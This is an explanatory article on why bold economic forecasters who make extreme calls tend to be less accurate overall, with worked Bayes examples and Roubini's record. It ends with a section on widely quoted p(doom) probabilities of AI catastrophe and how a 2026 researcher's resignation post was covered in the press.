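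Ashiya also found that in forecasts for the next year, each additional percentage point of distance from the consensus was associated with about 0.3 points more error. This contradicts an idea he had proposed with Takero Doi, that weak forecasters imitate others while strong ones are confident enough to stand apart. Comparing forecasters within the same industry did not support the idea either.

Bold forecasts can still contain useful information. In *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises* (2020), Félix, Kräussl and Stork studied forecasts of 43 US economic indicators from 1997 to 2016. When a few forecasters are far above the rest, they pull the mean forecast above the median. For 72% of the indicators, the gap between mean and median helped predict whether the official figure would be above or below the median. The figure tended to fall on the same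 side of the median as the bold minority's forecasts.

A forecaster can be right about the direction and still go much too far. If the median forecast is 2%, a bold forecaster says 4%, and the figure turns out to be 2.3%, the bold forecaster was right that it would beat the median but missed by 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the median. The result from Félix and colleagues is better evidence that outliers know something than that they behave strategically, because sincere forecasters with superior information would also pull the mean away from the median. The paper itself interprets the result as evidence of strategic behaviour.

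### Named and anonymous surveys

Comparing the forecasts economists make publicly with those they make anonymously may reveal strategic behaviour. If economists exaggerate to win attention, their named forecasts should be more spread out than their anonymous ones, and if they stay near the consensus to protect their reputations, less spread out. If they say what they believe, anonymity should make no difference.

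Marinovic and colleagues compared Business Week's named forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an anonymous US survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. The anonymous forecasts were even more spread out than the named ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that named forecasters hold back rather than exaggerate for publicity.

But the two surveys have different participants. If the anonymous one includes more consultants or fewer bank economists, its forecasts could vary more for reasons unrelated to anonymity. Anonymity may also make people careless, since nobody will hold them responsible for a bad forecast.

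Many participants in anonymous surveys don't prepare a separate forecast. *Biased Surveys*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Gemmi and Valchev (2023), cites a questionnaire that the European Central Bank sent to its anonymous panel. More than 90% of respondents in 2008, and more than 80% in 2013, said they submitted their latest existing forecast. Marinovic and colleagues had heard much the same from people in the industry. They suggest that economists may find it inconvenient to change a forecast, or worry that the survey's editor would notice if their private and public figures differed.

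An anonymous survey doesn't reveal what economists would forecast if publicity didn't matter, because they may reuse their public forecasts. If they do, their anonymous forecasts contain the same exaggeration or caution, and a difference in spread between anonymous and named surveys mostly reflects who took part. A better test would compare the same economist's forecasts in both. Even then, identical numbers could mean either that the public forecast was honest or that the economist had copied an exaggerated one.

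### Herding and overconfidence

Marinovic and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether stock analysts "herd", or stay close to one another's forecasts, because their careers depend on their reputations. Two studies from 2006, by Chen and Jiang and by Bernhardt and colleagues, found that analysts gave their private information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus, which would make sense if investors believed that analysts usually stay close to it. Other studies found more herding among inexperienced analysts. Agreement alone is weak evidence of herding, since analysts who have the same public information and little else will make similar forecasts even when they report their honest views.

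In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996), Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann looked for strategic behaviour in forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. In their models, less able forecasters try to look competent by revising their forecasts the way able forecasters do. The data did not fit these models. Raising a forecast by 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) relative to the previous month's consensus added between 5.6 and 7.9 basis points to the error. On average, forecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved only 2 to 4 basis points instead of 10.

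Ehrbeck and Waldmann argued that strategy couldn't easily explain this, because straying from the consensus made forecasters less accurate and made them look like their less able colleagues. They proposed that forecasters were sincerely overconfident. Laster and colleagues replied that a forecaster can build a reputation by occasionally being right, without imitating good forecasters. This reply is fair, because Ehrbeck and Waldmann's results are strong evidence against the idea that forecasters imitate more able colleagues, but not against the idea that they exaggerate to win a reputation.

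Marinovic and colleagues also found exaggeration, in 1,318 growth forecasts that Business Week published for the years 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 27%, when 13% would have made the forecasts most accurate. They treated each year's growth as an independent draw from the same distribution, so some of what they counted as a response to private evidence may have been a response to changing public news. Overconfidence could also explain the result.

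Gemmi and Valchev tried to tell the explanations apart by examining how forecasters respond to information that everyone can see. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters can look up the previous quarter's consensus before they forecast again. Someone who forecast 2% when the consensus was 3% should take that gap into account. If they do so correctly, the gap won't help predict their next error.

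In all 15 economic series that Gemmi and Valchev studied, forecasters moved too little towards the earlier consensus. For US output, if two forecasters revised by the same amount, but one started at the consensus and the other one point below it, the second's new forecast would be about 0.57 points too low on average relative to the first's. In most series, forecasters also overreacted to the rest of their new information. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that forecasters deliberately give too little weight to what everyone knows so that they stand out.

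They accept that people who overrate their own information could behave the same way, so they also compared the results with forecasts by Federal Reserve staff. These forecasts are made for internal use and the Fed releases them only after five years, so they bring the staff little publicity. For most of the 11 series, the staff forecasts showed neither bias. The exceptions were consumer prices, where only the response to the consensus was biased, and two measures of government spending.

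The comparison favours the strategic explanation, but not decisively. The Fed's estimate for output was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so the true effect could be almost as large as the private forecasters'. Fed economists also prepare their forecasts together, and discussion may cancel out individual overconfidence.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas defend overconfidence as the explanation. In their model, forecasters overestimate the quality of their own information and think it is better than other people's. They found that forecasters revised their inflation forecasts too much overall, but overreacted to some public information and underreacted to some, such as changes in the unemployment rate. Standard models of strategic forecasting do not predict this mixture.

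Survey participants also estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, which Broer and Kohlhas use as more direct evidence of overconfidence. Companies outside finance also revised their forecasts excessively. Some of these companies presumably gain less from publicity than banks do, although the survey's categories are too broad to confirm this.

Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreacted to the earlier inflation consensus, while Gemmi and Valchev found that they underreacted. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured the reaction. Broer and Kohlhas compared forecasters' errors with the level of the consensus, whereas Gemmi and Valchev compared them with the distance between the consensus and each forecaster's previous prediction. The second measure is better for judging whether forecasters give enough weight to colleagues who disagree with them. But forecasters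 who give too little weight may have a low opinion of their colleagues rather than a wish to stand out.

The differences between employers remain the best evidence that attention matters, unless overconfident people are more likely to start firms in their own names.

### How much of the spread attention can explain

In the Blue Chip panel, the kind of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. This could understate the effect of attention, because forecasters who want publicity equally will still choose different distances from the consensus to avoid sharing the credit.

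If every group had stayed as close to the consensus as the industrial companies did, the average distance from it would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.37 percentage points, or by 29%. This estimate attributes the whole difference between employers to publicity, although some of it may come from temperament, resources or economic theory. The estimate could also be too low, because industrial economists may enjoy publicity too and exaggerate their own forecasts somewhat.

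Gemmi and Valchev reach a similar figure for US output by a different route. In their model, each forecaster tries to minimize the expected value of

(forecast − outcome)² − λ(forecast − average forecast)²

where λ (lambda) measures how much the forecaster values standing apart from the others. At zero, forecasters say what they believe. For output, Gemmi and Valchev estimate λ at 0.47. Someone who believed growth would be 4%, and expected the average forecast to be 3%, would then say about 4.9%.

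They estimate that the variance of forecasters' true beliefs about output is only 44% of the variance of their published forecasts, which means the standard deviation is about a third smaller. But they assume that forecasters process information rationally, so their model counts any overconfidence as strategy. The model also attributes about 98% of the variance in forecasts of government spending to strategic behaviour, which is hard to believe because it would mean that economists privately agree about that spending almost completely.

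In the same model, exaggeration makes the consensus more accurate. Exaggerated forecasts reflect more of each economist's private evidence, and the errors in that evidence largely cancel out in the average. If everyone forecast honestly, the mean squared error of the consensus for output would be almost 50% larger. Someone who reads only one economist's forecast sees an exaggerated prediction and doesn't benefit from the averaging.

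Both calculations suggest that attention accounts for no more than about a third of the spread in US growth forecasts. The true share could be much smaller, because neither calculation removes the effect of sincere overconfidence.

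## Why a correct extreme prediction can indicate poor judgement

Forecasters can become famous through luck, without exaggerating. An article on dangardner.ca gives the example of Paul, the octopus that picked the winners of eight football matches in 2010. The chance of calling eight coin flips correctly is one in 256, so if 2,560 people guess, about ten will get all eight right.

Forecasters whose extreme predictions come true by luck may not realize that they were lucky. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which people bet on random events. Those who did well tended to credit their own skill, made riskier bets in the next round, and believed they could help others repeat their success.

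In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that famous forecasters may well be worse than other forecasters. If luck alone made them famous, they would be about as good as the rest.

### Why careful forecasters miss rare events

According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Denrell and Fang argue that extreme outcomes are very rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who trust their intuition or overreact to one piece of evidence predict extreme outcomes more often, so they are more likely to have predicted one when it happens.

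Suppose inflation averages 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and forecasters' evidence about next year's figure has errors of the same size. A careful forecaster predicts a figure halfway between 3% and what the evidence suggests, while an overreacting one ignores the average and predicts exactly what the evidence suggests.

The careful forecaster predicts inflation above 5% only when the evidence points above 7%, while the overreacting forecaster does so whenever it points above 5%. If inflation and the errors in the evidence both follow bell curves, the careful forecaster predicts 6% of the times inflation exceeds 5%, and the overreacting forecaster predicts 64% of them. But over all years, the overreacting forecaster's mean squared error is twice the careful forecaster's. A reporter who asked only who had foreseen the high inflation would therefore pick the forecaster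 who is less accurate overall.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that until autumn 2008 the bank's staff put the chance of a recession as deep as the one that had already begun at no more than 15%. They may have misjudged the evidence, but if the evidence was weak, one would expect careful forecasters to give a low probability.

### How much a correct call reveals

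Bayes' theorem shows how far a correct call should change an observer's opinion of a forecaster. Suppose a tenth of forecasters are careless and predict a crash 30% of the time, whatever the evidence. The rest are careful and predict a crash in 5% of the cases where one comes. After a crash, the chance that someone who called it is careless is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.075 = 40%

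Among 1,000 forecasters, 30 of the 100 careless ones and 45 of the 900 careful ones predicted the crash. Careless forecasters made up 10% of the group but 40% of those who were right.

Most people who called the crash are still careful, so one success is only weak grounds for suspicion. A second success gives stronger grounds. If members of each group are as likely to call a later, unrelated crash as they were to call the first, about nine careless forecasters and two careful ones will have called both, and 80% of the people with two successes will be careless. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence.

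A warning from someone who correctly predicted the last crash may be weak evidence that another is coming. Suppose crashes come in one year out of 20, and careful forecasters wrongly predict one in 0.2% of the other years. When careful forecasters predict a crash, they are right 57% of the time, compared with 5% for careless ones. But careful forecasters hardly ever predict crashes, so about 98% of the warnings from people who predicted the last crash come from careless forecasters. If someone who predicted the last crash predicts another for next year, the chance of one is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance in any year.

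The economist Robert Shiller had warned for years that house prices might fall. In *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?*, John Cochrane writes that listening to Shiller because he got the last prediction right is no more useful than the earlier advice to listen to Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, because he had got several right.

### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

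News organisations tend to review forecasts after dramatic events. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated how this affects forecasters' reputations. They generated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and made a third of the variation predictable. A well-informed forecaster accounted for all the predictable variation, and an uninformed one always predicted 0. An "extremist" knew as much as the well-informed forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

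| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster had by far the largest errors overall but the smallest on the outcomes that would make the news. Lerch and colleagues conclude that if people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. Judging forecasters this way is most misleading when little of the outcome is predictable, which is usually true of financial crises.

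*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted instead of by what happened. In the crash example, an observer who starts from the crash and looks for people who predicted it finds 75, but only 11% of the crash predictions from all years came true.

### The experiments and the Wall Street Journal survey

Denrell and Fang report that the results of two laboratory experiments were consistent with their model. Participants whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell says personality seemed to lead participants to make such predictions, whereas people outside the laboratory also have incentives such as television ratings.

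They then tested the idea on real forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's panel. According to a Boston Globe article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used predictions by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. They called a forecast extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average prediction, and counted how often economists made such forecasts when the outcome was also that far from the average.

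Economists with a higher share of correct extreme forecasts had larger errors overall. The trader Victor Niederhoffer, who criticized the study on Daily Speculations, gives the correlation as 0.53. If both measures follow bell curves, then in about two out of three pairs of economists, the one with the better record on extreme events would have the worse record overall. One economist made six correct extreme forecasts, more than any other, but missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

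Fang says in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions* that the pattern held for both unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad outcomes. The result therefore doesn't apply only to pessimists.

Denrell's example is Sung Won Sohn, whose prediction was the most accurate on the panel in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who expected high inflation, and he credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

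A correlation of 0.53 is large, but it rests on little data. If the survey ran every six months, as the Globe reports, three years contain only seven rounds. All the economists faced the same few surprises, so adding more economists would not make the estimate much more reliable. Different interest rates also tend to move together, so an economist who expected them to rise could have made several correct forecasts from one idea, and the six correct forecasts may reflect far fewer than six separate insights.

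The definition of "extreme" is also broad. In 2003, when short-term US interest rates were about 1%, a forecast only 0.2 percentage points from the average would have qualified. Such a forecast is much less daring than predicting a financial crisis, so the survey provides only indirect evidence about people who become famous for predicting one.

Niederhoffer objected to the short period and asked why Denrell and Fang had not used more recent data. He also argued that the result was built into their measure, because people who make many extreme forecasts will have large errors. He is partly right, since Denrell and Fang themselves attribute the result to this link. But if the boldest economists had also had the best information, those with the most hits would have had the smallest errors, so the result was not inevitable.

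Denrell chose this survey because he thought its participants had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce found that economists on the same panel whose firms were named after them made forecasts further from the average, so some of the bold forecasts may have been deliberately exaggerated. If so, Denrell and Fang's result would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

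The two researchers also compared hits and errors from the same three years. Testing whether fame predicts failure would require selecting forecasters for their hits in one period and scoring them in the next. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* builds on their finding but doesn't repeat the test. It uses forecasts of the German stock market and conjectures that weak forecasters make extreme predictions because they are more overconfident and rely too much on intuition.

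An earlier study of the panel also suggests that luck matters. According to the Cato Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found in 2002 that the people with the best records tended to have been forecasting for only a short time. Chance affects short records more, so the best and worst averages will usually belong to people who have made few forecasts.

### The later record of Nouriel Roubini

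Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous as "Dr. Doom" after the financial crisis of 2007–09. According to his website, he had predicted by mid-2006 that a housing bust would lead to a banking crisis and a severe global recession. Few economists forecast the crisis as well. RealClearMarkets' *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (2010) reports that he had first expected a dollar crisis and later turned to housing.

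Several of his other forecasts were specific enough to check:

- In August 2006 he put the chance of a US recession by the end of that year at 50% to 70%, according to Econlib (2008). The recession began in December 2007.
- In late 2008 and early 2009 he predicted that the authorities would have to close financial markets, that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, and that the S&P 500 would fall below 600. A Boston Globe article discussed by Econlib (2011) reports that the markets stayed open, oil ended the year near $80, and the index closed above 1,115.
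- At Davos in January 2009 he forecast recession across the advanced economies for all of 2009 and 2010, according to a Telegraph article that Crossing Wall Street quotes. These economies as a group grew in 2010.
- In July 2009 he said that the US recession would last 24 months, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Roubini Is Always Right* (2009) reports. It had ended the month before, after 18 months.
- In October 2010 he gave a 40% chance of a second US recession, according to FT Alphaville. The economy kept growing.
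- In early 2012 he expected China to face a crisis like that of 2008 in 2013 or 2014, according to investormind's *It Is Safe to Resume Ignoring the Prophets of Doom ... Right?* (2012). No such crisis came.
- In early 2020 he gave a 20% chance of a global recession, which he expected to result from a war between the United States and Iran, according to AIER. The pandemic caused one instead.

Three of these forecasts came with probabilities. With the midpoint of the 2006 range, the squared errors are 0.36 for 2006, 0.16 for 2010 and 0.64 for 2020. Their average, the Brier score, is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

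Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, and small changes would alter the result. If Roubini had given himself until the end of 2007, the first squared error would have been 0.16. His 20% forecast of a global recession in 2020 scored badly because it was too low, but a 5% forecast would have scored worse. Nearly all the misses of 2008 and 2009 came from the belief that the crisis would be deeper or longer than it was, so they aren't independent.

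Roubini was not always gloomy. Fortune (2014) reports that in May 2014 he thought many of the risks to the world economy had receded and joked that people should call him "Dr. Boom". This was a good call for the United States, which had no recession until 2020.

Neither Nouriel Roubini's critics nor his supporters offer a complete record of his predictions. The Boston Globe and the Telegraph collected his failed predictions after he became famous, while his website has a list headed "What Nouriel got right". The CFA Institute's *Nouriel Roubini* (2019) credits his analysis with "remarkable accuracy over the years" but gives no count. The specific predictions from 2008 to 2012 were mostly extreme and mostly wrong, which fits Denrell and Fang's argument. They don't show that he was less accurate than other economists, most of whom missed the crisis.

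### When a bold call deserves credit

Denrell and Fang's argument depends on careful forecasters missing most of the extreme events. If the evidence were good enough for the careful forecasters in the Bayes example to predict 60% of crashes, 540 of them would correctly predict a given crash, along with the same 30 careless ones. Careless forecasters would then make up only about 5% of those who were right, half their share of the whole group, so a correct prediction would be a sign of good judgement.

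Denrell distinguishes activities by how much luck they involve. He says nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by a fluke, but unskilled people can get rich trading stocks. A bold forecaster may also have information that others lack, as the minority forecasters studied by Félix and colleagues often did. People whose bold AI forecasts came true may have had such information too.

The forecaster's reasons can help an observer judge whether a call was lucky. FT Alphaville defends Roubini's 2006 speech warning the International Monetary Fund about housing, because the speech explained how a collapse in house prices could spread through the financial system. That explanation would have been useful even if the recession had been milder. Demand for expensive jeans is much weaker evidence about national inflation. But observers tend to find the reasoning behind a correct call convincing once they know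 the outcome, so ideally they should assess it before the event.

A long record is more reliable, provided it includes the years when nothing happened, which even a long list of successes leaves out. Suppose a forecaster in the Bayes example called a crash and went ten years without a false alarm. A careless forecaster would manage ten such years only about 3% of the time, and a careful one would do so 98% of the time, so the chance that this forecaster is careless falls from 40% to about 2%. If the record instead contained only the crash call and one false alarm, that chance would rise from 40% to about 99%.

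### When missing the event costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy measures such as the Brier score treat errors in either direction alike, but some errors do far more harm than others. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and an official with manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. Lerch and colleagues report that a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison in 2012. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. No one would have faced such charges over a false alarm, so a cautious scientist could reasonably conclude that warning too often is safer.

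Users of forecasts may also prefer too many warnings to too few. In the inflation example, the overreacting forecaster would catch about 130 more episodes of inflation above 5% than the careful one over 10,000 forecasts, but would raise about 630 more false alarms. If missing an episode does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, the overreacting forecaster is more useful despite being less accurate.

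Such users may get too few warnings from the consensus. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reports that economists are more likely to miss a recession than to predict one that never comes. A bank that could fail in a deep recession therefore has reason to listen to someone gloomier than the average economist.

High stakes don't make every alarmist useful, though. The overreacting forecaster responds to real evidence, but the careless forecasters in the Bayes example predict a crash 30% of the time whether or not one is coming, so their warnings provide no information about the risk. If a 5% chance of a crash justifies buying protection, an investor should buy it every year, whatever these forecasters predict. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore a warning based on good evidence.

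The careful forecaster could serve these users better by stating probabilities. When the evidence points to inflation of exactly 5%, the careful forecast is 4%, with about an 8% chance that inflation will exceed 5%. A company can then act on that 8% if high inflation would bankrupt it, or ignore it if the effect would be small.

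## Widely quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe

Well-known AI researchers and executives often state a probability that AI will destroy humanity. Nobody can check these figures against past outcomes, because the event has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be alive to check them.

### How p(doom) reached the press

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often put probabilities on their beliefs. A year later he warned readers against asking about it at an organisation that was seeking donations to save the world. The term seems to have remained rare until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion.

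One LessWrong user traces the later spread of the term p(doom) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described humanity's chances of survival as remote. In an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he replied that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. He wishes people would stop using the term.

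The press picked up the term in 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the risks. In July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled in his essay *p(doom)* (2023) a workshop where the icebreaker was to give one's name and p(doom). By December, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric* (2023) offered to show readers how to calculate their own score. The New York Times called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". Amanda Shendruk quotes and rejects that description in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

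### Figures that answer different questions

The table lists some of the best-known figures. The quotations from Christiano and Legg, and Hinton's higher figure, come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky's book. Hinton's lower figure comes from The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and LeCun's remark comes from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the figures for Amodei, Hubinger and Musk, and Shendruk reports Yudkowsky's. The Musk and Yudkowsky figures are journalists' summaries, not quotations.

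| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not specified |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not given | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next three decades |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Over 50% | An "existential threat" | Not specified |
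| Elon Musk | Not given | Up to 20% | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | The same |
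| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not given | Over 95% | Human extinction | Not specified |

Christiano gave his two figures together and for the same period, but one is more than twice the other because they describe different outcomes. A reporter could quote either as his p(doom).

The estimates also start from different dates. Hubinger's decade has already begun, while Christiano's begins only when someone builds the AI. A person might think there is a 50% chance that such AI will arrive soon enough to kill everyone in the next decade, and a 20% chance that it would do so if it arrived. The same person would then answer "20%" to a question like Christiano's and "10%" to one like Hubinger's. Yudkowsky's book title is also a prediction about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence,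 so his overall figure must depend on whether he expects anyone to build it.

Hinton's figures differ for another reason. In 2024 he said that his own reasoning pointed to more than 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to account for the opinions of people who disagreed. The lower figure may well be the better forecast, but averaging it with those people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

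LeCun's remark does not translate into a number. Someone who gave a nuclear holocaust a 10% chance this century could call AI doom a lot less likely than that and still mean 1%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put his estimate below 0.01%, a hundredth of that figure.

An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, and she said about 20%. William Leiss and Richard Smith, whose chart appears in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, advise caution in comparing such figures. They group people by whether each person thinks outside controls on AI would be enough, since readers can't tell this from the numbers alone.

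### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years there and at OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and said the safety work at each was inadequate for the pressure it was under. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private.

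The probability that journalists quoted came from Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader at the company, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

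By 10 September, Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Politicians responded to Coxon's post within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

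Anthropic was weeks from going public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Axios accepted neither explanation and noted that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar figures for years.

The outcome of the share sale does little to settle whether the post was marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post might complicate the sale. But Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found investors untroubled and described the prospect of an AI apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". In November the company raised $81.3 billion, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of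 “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The post evidently did not ruin the sale, but investors had plenty of other reasons to buy.

Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Hubinger was still an Anthropic employee, and one post isn't enough to establish what the figures given by people in his position reflect.

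### What gets lost on the way to a headline

The Next Web noted that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that such probabilities are not measurements. Other accounts were less precise. The Information, for example, summarized the post as a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger had written "we" when discussing the possibility, but he mentioned the ten-year timeframe only in his personal estimate.

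Shendruk quoted the post accurately but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, perhaps by confusing it with Coxon's "end of the decade". This error makes the estimate much more alarming, since a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030 if the risk were the same every year. The computer scientist Cal Newport also quoted Hubinger's words, but he presented the warning as a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

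Christiano had a similar experience in 2023. On 3 May, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his estimate of the chance that AI would take over and leave many or most humans dead. The Independent's headline the same day gave a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". Both figures are close to estimates in Christiano's own list, which has 20% for most humans dying and 46% for a ruined future. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that two experts disagreed.

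The estimate attributed to a person can change between reports even when that person has said nothing new. Within eight days in September 2026, Scribner put Musk's estimate at around 20%, Axios at as high as 20%, and Shendruk at 10–30%. Shendruk also defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, whereas Amodei had told Axios only that things might go "really, really badly". For Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is among the most pessimistic, Scribner gives 99.99% and TechRadar 99.999999%, which imply survival chances of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million respectively.

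Researchers also misquote each other. Hinton once said Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of catastrophe. The website for Yudkowsky's book denies this and calls 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence".

Perhaps the most serious omission when these probabilities are quoted is the speakers' own doubts. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". In a BBC interview quoted in Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Legg said much the same in 2011. Scribner and Harford could include Hinton's remarks because they were writing about p(doom) itself. Axios's shorter list gives Hinton's 10–20% without his doubts or the three-decade timeframe.

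When a probability is quoted without the speaker's doubts, people outside the field may misunderstand it. Axios explains that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders are more likely to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

### Whether higher numbers get more coverage

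No known content analysis measures whether higher estimates, or the people who give them, receive more coverage. The examples are mixed. TechRadar put Yampolskiy's near-certainty of catastrophe at the top of its article and LeCun's near-zero estimate in the text. Scribner's list of estimates also starts with those two men. This fits the "Rolodex hypothesis", since each article pairs an optimist with a pessimist. But the biggest story grew out of an estimate of more than 10%, although Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy had been making far worse predictions for years.

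Hubinger's job probably mattered more than his number. The Next Web treated the figure as newsworthy because the person paid to work on the problem was willing to state it under his own name. Lichtenberg emphasizes that the warning came after Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly, so a warning about AI reached an audience already hostile to the industry.

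He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Hubinger's estimate is better than Sharma's or Hinton's warnings.

To isolate the effect of the number, a researcher would need to compare people of similar standing who gave different estimates at about the same time. Even then, pessimists may give more interviews because they think the subject is urgent.

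### Arguments over asking for the number

On his online interview show *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira asks guests for their p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe. He says the difference between 30% and 70% is hardly worth discussing, but more than a third of his guests either object to the idea of such a probability or give a figure below 10% or above 90%, and their policy views often follow from this. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark said over 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball said under 0.1%, which Shapira thought explained most of their disagreement about what governments should do.

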